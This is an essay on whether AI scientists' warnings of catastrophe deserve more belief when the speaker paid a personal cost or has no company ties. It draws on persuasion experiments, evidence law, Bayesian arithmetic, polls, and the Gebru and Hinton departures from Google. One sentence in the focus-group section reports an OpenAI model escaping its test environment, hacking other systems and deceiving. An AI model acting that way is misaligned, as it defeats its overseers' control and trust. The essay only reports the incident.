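# Personal cost and company ties in the credibility of AI scientists' warnings

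## Why a speaker's interests bear on whether to believe a warning

Since the early 2020s, a growing number of the scientists who build or study artificial intelligence have warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Some of these scientists hold university posts. Others work for frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable AI models, and a few founded or run one. Others have resigned from such companies, sometimes giving the danger as their reason.

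People with different interests often give nearly the same warning about AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Professors signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Such a warning sounds like expert opinion from a professor and like testimony from someone who resigned last week. From a chief executive it can sound like advertising, since a product that might end the world must be powerful, or like a bid for regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. It is not obvious why a speaker's salary should bear on a question about machines when the words are the same.

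The reasoning below concerns whether an audience ought to believe the person who resigned more than the person who stayed. Whether audiences actually do is a separate question, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Knowing and telling

Research on persuasion divides credibility into expertise, which is whether the speaker is likely to know, and trustworthiness, which is whether they are likely to say what they believe. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* traces this division to a group at Yale in the 1950s. A speaker can have one without the other. *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility* describes focus groups on where people look for information about medicines. Some participants treated the drug companies as the official source, while others preferred government agencies and universities because they thought them impartial.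 The manufacturer knows the drug best but also earns the most from praise of it. Frontier AI companies are in much the same position. Their staff see new models before outsiders do, and many own shares whose value depends on what outsiders think.

A speaker's interests bear mainly on their trustworthiness. An interested speaker stands to gain if the audience believes them. An independent speaker has no pay, shares or job that depends on the companies under discussion, but may have other interests, such as a book to sell or a grant to win. A warning is against interest if the speaker can expect to lose money, position or reputation by giving it.

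*Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2001) sets out the usual account of why a speaker's interests matter to a listener. When speakers take the side that benefits them, the listener cannot tell whether they hold the view because it is true or because it benefits them. If they argue against their own interests, the listener infers that they had a reason strong enough to overcome self-interest, the obvious one being that the view is true. This inference is less certain when speakers go against a group they belong to, because that can look like disloyalty as well as honesty. Experiments have tested both ideas. The second matters for anyone who leaves a company and then criticises the colleagues who stayed.

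It can be hard to tell whether a warning serves or harms the speaker's interests. A chief executive who calls the company's own technology dangerous may attract investors, but may also frighten customers and invite regulation, so the warning can look self-serving or self-damaging depending on which effect the listener thinks is larger. What a speaker knowingly risked by speaking is evidence of sincerity, but what they lost in the end is not. Someone who risked a fortune and kept it has given the same evidence as someone who risked a fortune and lost it, while someone who lost a fortune without expecting to has given no such evidence.

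Resigning complicates this further, because it can free people to speak without much financial loss. Employees may avoid criticising their company in public because they fear dismissal or feel loyal to it. Leaving removes most of that pressure, unless they have signed a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids criticising a former employer. Much of a senior researcher's pay comes as shares, and those that have vested, meaning that they now belong to the employee, are not forfeited on leaving. Well-known scientists can also expect other offers. Someone near retirement gives up only a few years of salary, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 at 75 and could then speak freely. People in that situation become close to independent speakers, which is valuable, but an audience that assumes resigning ruined their careers may be crediting them with a sacrifice they did not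 make.

### Disinterestedness and the authority of science

University scientists start with an advantage in credibility, and its source is older than AI. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942), which became a standard account of how science governs itself, named disinterestedness as one of science's four norms. The sociologist Robert Merton explained the rarity of fraud by the way the institution works. Other experts can check a result, so even a scientist who only wants to advance has a reason to be honest. He saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists are unusually selfless.

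This account suits a laboratory finding better than a forecast of catastrophe. Nobody can repeat an event that has not happened, so a professor's estimate of its probability does not face the kind of test Merton had in mind. He also thought the controls weaken when scientists address the public instead of one another. Lay people often cannot tell a genuine claim to scientific authority from a spurious one, so interested parties can claim that authority for themselves. When a professor with no stake in the companies warns about AI on television, peers have examined the professor's record but have not examined the warning in the same way.

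Under the norm of universalism, scientists must not judge a claim by who makes it. That is good advice for people who can test the claim, but a legislator who cannot test it has little to go on except the source, so the speaker's interests are relevant evidence.

Political scientists have a related idea, the epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on how experts influence governments, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim, so having an aim does not disqualify them. On this account, they differ from an interest group in that they would withdraw from the policy debate if contrary findings undermined their beliefs about causes. A useful test for anyone who warns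 about AI, whether professor or founder, is what they would have to learn before they stopped.

It is doubtful that the scientists who warn about AI form an epistemic community in Haas's sense. Cross (2013) observed in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that later researchers applied the concept mostly to groups of scientists, so their profession is no obstacle. But prominent AI researchers dispute the central causal claim, that more capable systems are likely to escape human control. Haas noted that when experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the matter more than technical merit does. He added that a shared faith in scientific method does not protect scientists from the pressures of the institutions that employ them. He was writing about government departments, but the point applies at least as well to a company that pays its scientists in shares. He also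 held that even a real consensus is accepted belief and may still be wrong.

### Statements against interest in court

American federal courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts, but Rule 804(b)(3) makes an exception for statements against the speaker's interest. In the current text of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, published by the U.S. Courts, the exception covers a statement that, at the time, ran so strongly against the speaker's property or financial interests, or so exposed the speaker to a lawsuit or prosecution, that no reasonable person would have made it without believing it. The Advisory Committee's notes base the exception on the assumption that people do not say things that damage themselves unless they are satisfied, for good reason, that those things are true.

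The rule is more careful than the popular version of the idea, because it considers the harm to the speaker's interests that could be expected at the time of speaking, and concerns what the speaker believed rather than whether the speaker was right. In its notes on a neighbouring exception, for the statements of dying people, the Advisory Committee points out that a separate rule still requires first-hand knowledge. A former employee of an AI company may well have first-hand knowledge of a safety test the company skipped, but nobody has first-hand knowledge of a future catastrophe.

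The exception also applies only when the witness is unavailable, because the drafters preferred testimony in person and under questioning. A scientist who has resigned is usually available and willing to talk. Their answers to hard questions from a committee or a journalist are a better basis for judging the warning than an inference from the lost salary.

In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far a damaging admission lends credibility to the statements made with it. Police had stopped a driver, Reginald Harris, with 19 kilograms of cocaine in the boot of a rented car. Harris told a federal agent that he was carrying the drugs for a man named Williamson. He then refused to testify, and the trial court let the agent repeat the whole account to the jury. The Supreme Court set the judgment aside. Admitting that he knew about the cocaine damaged Harris,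 but naming Williamson did him little harm and might have earned him a shorter sentence. The Court held that the hearsay exception for self-damaging statements covered only the remarks that were individually self-damaging because "One of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth". Justice Kennedy would have also admitted neutral remarks that came with a confession, while Justice Ginsburg would have excluded everything Harris said because she thought that, having been caught with the drugs, he was mainly trying to shift the blame.

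The claims in a warning about AI can be sorted the same way. A founder who says "Our models may be dangerous" appears to be speaking against their own interests. "So governments should let only careful companies build them" carries no such risk and may be very profitable for the founder, and it does not become more believable by following the first claim. Similarly, if a person who resigns takes a risk by accusing a former employer of breaking a promise, that risk makes the accusation more credible, but a forecast of extinction in the next paragraph still has to be judged on its own merits.

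In criminal cases, even a self-damaging remark needs support before a court can admit it as evidence. An amendment that took effect in December 2024 settled a disagreement among judges about what counts as support. According to the committee note in *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, a court must now consider independent evidence for and against the statement, such as proof that a person who confessed was near the crime.

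### How much a warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts numbers on all this. In terms of odds it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the listener gives the claim before hearing the warning, and the posterior odds are the odds the listener should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the warning's weight as evidence by how many times more probable the warning is if the claim is true than if it is false.

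The figures in this example are invented, and only the pattern matters. A listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious, or odds of 1 to 9. The speaker is an AI scientist with some insight into the matter. The probability that the speaker believes the danger is serious is 0.6 if it is and 0.3 if it is not.

Suppose speakers lose little by warning and may profit from it, so that 90% of believers and 60% of non-believers warn. If the danger is real, the chance of hearing a warning is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. If it is not, the chance is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69. The likelihood ratio is 0.78 / 0.69, or about 1.13, so a warning should raise the listener's probability that the danger is real from 10% to about 11%.

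Suppose that giving the warning requires a personal sacrifice, which only 10% of believers and 0.1% of non-believers will make. The chance of hearing the warning is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0604 if its claim is true, and 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0307 if it is false. The ratio is about 1.97, so the listener should now give the claim a probability of about 18%.

So the costly warning deserves a fair amount more belief, but raising the personal cost further adds almost nothing. If the cost rises until no non-believer would speak, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, whatever share of believers still comes forward. It cannot go higher, because even when the listener is certain that the speaker believes the warning, that belief may still be wrong. The table gives the listener's final probability that the danger is real, both for this speaker and for a better-informed one, who believes in a false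 danger with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3.

| How many times likelier a believer is to warn than a non-believer | Listener's final probability, original speaker | Listener's final probability, better-informed speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (the cheap warning) | 11% | 12% |
| 10 | 16% | 27% |
| 100 (the costly warning) | 18% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 40% |

Expertise and trustworthiness multiply each other's effect on a warning's credibility. Better information adds one percentage point when the speaker gives up little by issuing the warning, and about twenty when the speaker gives up a lot.

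In these calculations, a warning's credibility depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it if convinced than if not, and a sacrifice is only one way to widen that gap. Suppose a professor with nothing at stake would warn with probability 50% if convinced and 2% if not. If the professor is as accurate as the original speaker, the ratio is about 1.88 and the listener ends at 17%, less than a percentage point below the figure for a warning that involves a sacrifice. On these numbers, removing the speaker's stake raises credibility much more than adding a sacrifice does. A professor who craves attention would be more tempted to warn without being convinced, so their warning would be weaker evidence.

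The calculations make the questionable assumption that believers are equally willing to make a personal sacrifice whether or not the danger is real. If a real danger leaves stronger evidence, people who have seen that evidence will be more confident and more willing to give something up, so a sacrifice is some evidence that the warning is accurate. If 15% of believers make the sacrifice when the danger is real and 10% do when it is not, the ratio rises to about 2.9, which brings the listener's estimate of the probability of danger to 25%. How much to allow for this depends on whether strong conviction in this field comes from strong evidence or from temperament and social circle, which an outsider can seldom tell.

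The same calculation applies to silence. When speakers have little to lose by warning, one who says nothing should lower the listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to about 7%. When they have a lot to lose, silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.97 and should barely change the estimate. One employee who stays on and keeps quiet is therefore very weak evidence that all is well, though the silence of thousands of employees at a large company may together be stronger evidence.

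### One resignation among thousands

The worked example assumed that the listener had a single speaker in mind from the start. In the news, however, the public hears only about whichever employee happens to resign.

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, each of whom resigns with a public warning with probability 0.2% if the danger is serious and 0.1% if it is not. If a listener had picked one employee in advance, that employee's resignation would have a likelihood ratio of 2. But the chance that at least one of the 5,000 resigns is 1 − 0.998^5000, or more than 99.99%, if the danger is serious, and 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%, if it is not. That ratio is only 1.007, so a listener who put the chance of serious danger at 10% should still put it at about 10% after hearing that someone resigned. The person who resigned may have been sincere and may have given up a lot, but a workforce of that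 size will contain a few sincere pessimists whether or not they are right.

Knowing how many scientists resigned would tell the listener more. With these probabilities, the company should expect about ten such resignations if the danger is serious and about five if it is not. A full count of exactly ten has a ratio of about 7 and would raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 43%. A full count of exactly five has a ratio of about 0.2 and would lower it. In practice, nobody knows the underlying rates, and the departures are not independent. Colleagues read the same memos and talk to each other, and one resignation can prompt the next, so ten in the same month may represent fewer than ten separate judgements. Contracts that buy silence, by contrast, make the count understate the number of such judgements.

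Seniority helps because there are few senior people, a reason that has little to do with prestige. If the listener had been watching only the ten heads of research, with the same individual probabilities, the chance of at least one resignation would be about 2% if the danger is serious and 1% if it is not, so the ratio would return to nearly 2. A head of research also tends to know more than a recent recruit, which raises the ceiling on the ratio, as it did for the better-informed speaker.

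Access to private facts also raises a speaker's credibility, if those facts bear on the danger. Somebody who has read the results of unpublished safety tests can be right for reasons that no outsider has, while somebody who worked on billing software at the same company gains little credibility from having worked there. Insiders with relevant knowledge help most by saying what the facts are. If a former employee reports which model failed which test, and in what month, journalists can ask for the document, the company has to confirm or deny the report, and other staff can contradict it. How much the speaker gave up to report it then matters much less.

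## What experiments and polls show about speakers' interests

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether listeners trust speakers more for arguing against their own interests. Mostly they do, though it depends on whose interests the speaker argues against, and the extra trust can make listeners less careful. Hardly any of this work concerns AI. Research on AI warnings consists mainly of opinion polls and tests of news items, which seldom separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the message.

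### Arguing against oneself

In the best-known experiment, reported in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had participants read an interview with either a criminal or a prosecutor, who argued for giving law enforcement either more power or less. The criminal had no persuasive effect when he argued for less power, but when he argued for more, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor who made the same case. Participants had learned nothing good about him, so the gain came from his arguing against his own interest.

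Eagly, Wood and Chaiken looked more closely at the cause in *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effects on Opinion Change* (1978). They gave participants a political speech in favour of environmental protection and varied what participants knew about the speaker beforehand. Sometimes the speaker's background led them to expect that position, and sometimes his audience did, because a politician addressing environmentalists will probably praise the environment. Participants thought the speaker less biased, and moved further towards his view, when he said the opposite of what they had expected. He also seemed insincere when he told an audience what it wanted to hear, whereas a one-sided background made him seem biased but not dishonest.

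Both results fit the idea that listeners attribute a statement to the facts when self-interest cannot explain it. According to Petty and colleagues, earlier studies had consistently found that listeners rate such a speaker as more trustworthy and the message as more valid. A speaker's trustworthiness does not fully justify the higher rating of the message, since a sincere speaker can be mistaken, but listeners appear to extend their trust from the speaker to the claim.

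People also check arguments less carefully when a speaker goes against his own interest. Petty and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Priester and Petty in which participants read either strong or weak arguments. Those who saw the speaker go against his own interest trusted him more and distinguished less between strong and weak arguments. The effect was clearest among people who do not much enjoy thinking hard, while people who enjoy it read carefully regardless of who was speaking.

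### Arguing against one's own group

Petty and colleagues tested in two experiments whether speakers who argue against their group's interests, as a departing employee may, earn as much trust as those who argue against their own interests.

In the first experiment, 66 Ohio State University students read the opening of an essay by a student called Bill Johnston about who deserved a scholarship. For some readers, Johnston was a finalist for a single award and argued either for himself or for another finalist. For others, the awards would go to a whole group, and Johnston, who was Black and whose parents were not alumni, argued either for minority students or for the children of alumni. None of the readers belonged to either group, so they had nothing to gain.

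Readers rated Johnston's trustworthiness on a scale from −3 to +3. He scored 1.86 when he put another finalist ahead of himself and 0.83 when he recommended himself. He scored 0.87 when he argued against his own group and 1.36 when he argued for it, a difference that could be due to chance. In a follow-up with 48 participants, which also included a White child of alumni who argued for minority students, going against one's group again brought no gain in trust (1.42 versus 1.38). Readers were surprised in every case, so surprise alone does not produce trust. Their explanations suggest that perceived selflessness made the difference. About 39% of those who saw Johnston give up the single award called him selfless or something similar, but nobody who read about the group awards mentioned selfishness or selflessness.

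The second experiment, with 288 students, tested how closely people read. The writer supported free tuition for his own group or another group, and his article contained either strong or weak arguments. The table gives readers' average support for the proposal on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Whom the writer supported | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| His own group | 5.04 | 4.83 |
| Another group | 5.94 | 4.65 |

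The quality of the writer's arguments made almost no difference when he took his own group's side, but when he took the other side, strong arguments scored about 1.3 points higher than weak ones. People read him more closely when he went against his group, which helped him only if his arguments were strong.

These results suggest that how an audience responds to a departing employee could depend on which part of the story it notices. Emphasis on forfeited shares should lead readers to trust the employee and give the warning little scrutiny, while emphasis on the break with colleagues should lead them to examine the reasons more closely without adding trust. Petty and colleagues did not compare the effects of the two kinds of sacrifice on scrutiny in the same experiment, and they did not show directly that surprise caused the closer reading. They also deliberately chose groups that nobody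 can join or leave. An employee chose the company and can leave it, so listeners may judge the disloyalty differently.

### Honest but biased

An "interested" speaker may be shading the truth for gain, or their position may have biased their judgement without their noticing. Wallace, Wegener and Petty separated the two in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* (2020), finding that people can regard a source as both biased and honest, and that perceived bias lowers credibility even after accounting for doubts about honesty and expertise. For example, a grandmother who calls her grandson the best pianist in the school is probably sincere, but few people would rely on her opinion when hiring a pianist.

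A costly resignation makes a scientist's warning look more honest, but does little to make it look unbiased. It may even make the scientist seem more biased, because people may doubt that someone who gave up a career for a cause still weighs the evidence objectively. A founder who built a company on the idea that AI is dangerous, or a professor who has argued the point for ten years, could also be completely honest and still have a skewed view.

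A change of mind may help here. In a companion paper, *Influences of Source Bias That Differ from Source Untrustworthiness* (2020), the same three psychologists found that a switch of position surprises people more when it comes from a biased source than from an unbiased one. People expect a biased source to stick to its side, but they expect less consistency from a dishonest one, so its reversals surprise them less. A scientist who dismissed the danger for years before warning about it has at least not defended the same position all along.

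Experts also discount interested sources, even when they can inspect the evidence. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent 503 American internists summaries of trials of three imaginary drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied the quality of each trial and whether its funding was attributed to a drug company, to the National Institutes of Health (the main American public funder of medical research) or to no named source.

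The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones. But when a summary named a drug company as the funder, they rated the same methods as less rigorous, and their odds of being more willing to prescribe the drug were 32% lower than when it named no funder. A drop in trial quality from medium to poor lowered those odds by about as much, 36%. Compared with public funding, company funding roughly halved the odds. The reduction was about the same for the best trials as for the worst.

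It is reasonable to trust a company's trials somewhat less, because the company can choose which to run and which to publish, and a summary of a single trial would not reveal those choices. The finding is harder to apply to AI warnings, because it is often unclear whether a warning serves the company's interest.

### Speakers who do not follow their own advice

Heads of AI companies face a further problem because they are building the technology they warn about. The closest experiments concern climate researchers. Attari, Krantz and Weber described two large online surveys in *Statements about Climate Researchers' Carbon Footprints Affect Their Credibility and the Impact of Their Advice* (2016). Participants read about a researcher who advised people to fly less, save energy at home or use public transport, and whose own energy use varied between descriptions. A large footprint greatly reduced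 the researcher's credibility and made participants less inclined to follow the advice, whether or not they thought climate change was important.

Participants were not wholly unreasonable, since a researcher's flights may reflect how urgent the researcher thinks the problem is, even though they have no bearing on the physics of the atmosphere. In later experiments by the same team, published in 2019, a large footprint also reduced support for the policies the speaker advocated, but speakers who had since cut their footprint regained much of the lost credibility.

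By analogy, a scientist who helped to build powerful AI and then stopped might gain credibility from stopping, regardless of how much they gave up. The analogy is weaker for founders who continue, because they commonly argue that less careful people would build the technology if they did not. Climate scientists have no similar justification for flying to conferences. The climate experiments didn't present participants with such an excuse, so they cannot show whether an audience would accept it.

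### What the public thinks of AI scientists and executives

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania to compare public views of AI scientists and of scientists in general. In the February 2025 round, 1,716 respondents from a national American panel answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Higher scores in the table are always more favourable.

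| Item | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 |
| Share the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 |
| Unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 0.45 |
| Able to overcome bias | 2.77 | 3.19 | 0.42 |
| Fraud prevented | 3.11 | 3.17 | 0.06 |

The public doubts AI scientists' honesty and impartiality more than their competence. Merton argued that institutions keep science honest more than scientists' characters do. Respondents thought AI science prevents fraud about as well as other science does, so they seem to distrust the scientists or their aims rather than the institutions. The lowest score, 2.33, was for avoiding unintended consequences, and many of the scientists who warn about AI would make the same complaint.

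None of the items mentions money or employers, and respondents had to decide whether an "AI scientist" is a professor or someone at OpenAI. If most pictured a company employee, the low score for trustworthiness may be weak evidence of how people see university scientists. The scores depended little on politics. On the combined scale, liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, compared with a gap of 0.85 points for scientists in general.

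Lahiri (2026), in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers? Even less trusted*, reported a poll by CNBC and Generation Lab in which most of the 1,088 respondents distrusted each of nine AI leaders to act responsibly. Distrust was lowest for Satya Nadella of Microsoft (65%) and highest for Alex Karp of the data company Palantir (81%). About 75% distrusted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and about the same share distrusted Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Amodei is far better known than Pichai for warning about AI, so a reputation for warnings does not seem to have earned him much trust of this kind.

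Distrust is milder in Europe and the United States combined. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. In that survey, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

Few polls compare scientists with companies directly. In one reported by Echo Group, 29% of respondents wanted independent scientists to have the most say in how AI is developed, and 24% wanted technology companies to. The lead is small, and the question was about who should decide, not whom to believe. Lahiri likewise notes that only 36% of the CNBC respondents wanted an independent expert body to set the rules, so people may distrust executives without wanting to put experts in charge.

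There seems to be no poll of the public on whether companies exaggerate the danger of their own products. The closest evidence is Axios' *Expert survey* (2023), in which 56% of computer science professors at leading American research universities called AI executives "extremely" or "somewhat" disingenuous in their calls for regulation. But an executive can be disingenuous about wanting regulation and still believe the warnings about danger, so the survey does not fully settle whether executives exaggerate.

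### Distrusting the company and fearing the technology

People who distrust AI companies may not simply dismiss the companies' warnings. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 1,099 American adults to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, collected between May and July 2023. People who trusted AI companies more tended to see less risk in AI, with a correlation of −0.39.

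People who trusted companies more were also less supportive of restrictions. After adjusting for demographics and other kinds of trust, each standard deviation of extra trust in companies went with 0.27 standard deviations less support for slowing AI down and 0.11 less for banning the most advanced systems. Each standard deviation of extra trust in government went with 0.23 more support for slowing and 0.20 more for bans. But on its own, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05). The link appears only when comparing people who trust companies and AI systems to a similar degree.

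Bullock and colleagues then accounted for how much risk each person saw in AI. The link between trusting companies and opposing bans disappeared, and the link with opposing a slowdown roughly halved. So a good part of the apparent effect of company trust may arise because people who trust the companies are less frightened of AI. The survey cannot show whether trust makes people feel safe or people who feel safe see no reason for distrust.

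The people most inclined to believe a founder are, on average, the least worried about AI. Those who distrust founders may dismiss a founder's warning as a sales pitch, take it as an admission, or see untrustworthy builders as part of the danger. A low trust score for an executive is therefore very weak evidence of how many people accept that executive's warnings.

The polls of autumn 2026 fit this pattern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published about six weeks after Lahiri's article, found 73% of Americans concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported that a Politico poll from the same month showed most Americans accept AI leaders' claim that the technology could destroy humanity. But this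 does not show that Americans believe the claim because AI leaders make it, since by then they had also heard it from professors, former employees and many films.

### Tests of AI warnings

Several groups have shown people real warnings about AI and measured how their views changed. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks, ran ten surveys in December 2022, each with 50 American or Dutch participants. It asked them to list events that might cause human extinction within a century, showed them an article or video about AI, and asked again. On average, 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up, which the Observatory counted as raised awareness. The figure ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

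There was no control group that saw something else. Participants who had just watched a video about AI and then had to list threats to humanity could guess what interested the researchers, so some of the increase may be politeness. Comparing the ten items avoids part of this problem, because all the participants faced the same pressure, but the items differed in outlet, speaker, length, format and argument all at once. A CNN video did unusually well. One commenter on the online summary credited the scientific reputation of Stephen Hawking, who appears in the video, and another credited the smooth delivery of the author James Barrat, but the data fit both explanations.

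The Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans in April 2023. Awareness rose for 52% of those who read an *Economist* article and for about 30% of those who saw either of two Fox News items. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in *The Economist*, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox items. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade better. But with only 50 people per item, a gap such as 48% against 30% has a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in sixteen.

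Two of the seven items appeared in the same magazine, *Time*. One was by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI risk at a nonprofit institute and has no university post. The other was by Otto Barten, the Observatory's own director, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer science professor. Average estimates of the chance of extinction rose by 11 percentage points after Yudkowsky's article and by about 4 after Barten and Yampolskiy's. The two articles make different arguments in very different tones, so this difference does not show that professors persuade less.

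*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk among people at a Harvard talk and discussion rose from 50% to 70%, and that people who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. Everyone heard the same speakers, so there is no comparison group. The median of 50% before the event also suggests that the audience was unlike the general public.

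Randomised tests have mostly varied the message. Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to choose the most and least compelling of 18 short messages, and those about existential risk came last, behind those about jobs, children and three other themes. Messages that appealed to consensus or to other people's opinions also did less well than messages about tangible harms, so naming impressive supporters may not be a reliable way to persuade. Participants were choosing what would move them to act, for example by signing a petition, so they may have believed the messages about existential risk but still preferred to sign a petition about jobs.

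Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied the speaker. They gave 2,142 Americans either no message or a positive or negative one about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to a scientist or to the news media. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative message lowered opinions of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from the news. The messenger made a detectable difference to only one of the many outcomes, a preference about refrigerators. This shows that a message's content can matter much more than the choice of messenger. But the journalists in this experiment were reporting scientists' findings, so both versions rested on the same authority, and neither messenger had an obvious stake in the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that speakers'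 interests are irrelevant.

The most direct evidence about founders comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers sessions held that July and August, in which American conservatives and liberals registered their reactions to a script as they listened. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. The new script was much more persuasive, and the danger sounded real to participants rather than conjectural.

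Engagious gives no figures and changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so the comparison is loose. It still suggests that a checkable fact can persuade people who will not take an executive's word. The split between liberals and conservatives is also larger than the Annenberg figures on AI scientists suggest. This may be because Musk and Altman are political figures and an unnamed scientist is not, or because the public's views shifted in the eighteen months between the studies. In both rounds, participants supported specific safety rules, and in July they did so whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

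### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomised what a person stood to lose by giving a warning about AI, but one came close to randomising affiliation. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a study of 635 Chinese adults from April 2026. Each participant looked for 40 seconds at a mock post on Weibo, a Chinese social network, about a visible or an invisible risk of AI. The study randomly attributed the post to scientists, AI companies, governments, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI. Participants then rated how credible the post was.

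Zhang describes the study's design but leaves the results to a separate manuscript. With about 106 people per source, the study was likely to detect a difference between scientists and companies only if the difference was at least 0.4 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. The posts also came from categories of source, and none came from a particular person who had taken a risk or given anything up.

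A better test would keep the warning's wording the same and change only what participants learn about the speaker. The 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety would work well because researchers could truthfully attribute it to either a professor or a chief executive. Other participants would see the statement with no name attached, and a control group would see nothing about AI. Asking for opinions only once, afterwards, would remove the hint that a repeated question gives.

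A separate experiment should test how sacrifice affects credibility, probably using an invented former employee and telling participants so at the end. One group would read that she expected to lose her shares by speaking out and did lose them, a second that she expected to lose them but kept them, and a third that she lost them unexpectedly. A fourth group would read that she stood to lose nothing, as a baseline. If listeners reason well, they should find the first two speakers equally credible and the third less so. If they simply respond to suffering, they will find the second less credible than the first and third.

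The researchers would also need speakers who say that the danger is small. Otherwise, a high score for the professor could mean only that people like professors. They should also ask participants whether the warning helps or harms the speaker, because two people who read the same chief executive's warning may disagree about that and adjust their trust in opposite directions. Separate questions about the speaker's honesty, bias and knowledge would show which of these people doubt, and a mixture of strong and weak arguments would show whether a speaker's sacrifice makes people stop checking the arguments.

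Experiments like these need many participants. Suppose that participants' estimates of the chance of catastrophe have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and that a speaker's sacrifice shifts the average by 5. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 390 people in each group, or nearly 800 for one comparison. Testing whether a sacrifice shifts the average by 5 points more for a company scientist than for a professor takes about four times as many people in total.

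## Two departures from Google: Timnit Gebru in 2020 and Geoffrey Hinton in 2023

Until someone runs such experiments, the best evidence on how personal cost affects the reception of a warning about AI comes from real cases, and two occurred at Google within two and a half years. Both involved large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word. Timnit Gebru, who jointly led Google's team on the ethics of AI, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of these models. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make the models possible, left in the spring of 2023 and warned that AI might one day take control from people. Hinton became known for giving up his job to speak out, though Gebru seems to have lost more by leaving.

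### Hinton's reasons for leaving

On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* published an interview in which Hinton explained why he had just left Google. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, picked out his main worries: that fake text and images might leave people unable to tell what is true, that AI might take over more than the drudgery in their jobs, and that companies were scaling the systems up before knowing whether they could control them. Hinton did not blame Google, which he called a "proper steward" of the technology.

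Hinton tweeted the same day that he had not left Google to criticise it. CNN reported that he wanted to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", and that he thought the company had behaved very responsibly. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he said that he had good things to say about Google and that they were "more credible if I don't work for Google".

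That reasoning is sound, and it applies to praise as well as warnings. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, responded to Hinton's resignation by saying the company remained committed to a responsible approach. He would probably have said so whether or not it was true, so his statement is very weak evidence. Hinton's praise of Google is stronger evidence because he no longer had a salary to protect. He may still have been biased, because people often think well of an employer that treated them well, and Google had let him work on largely what he liked.

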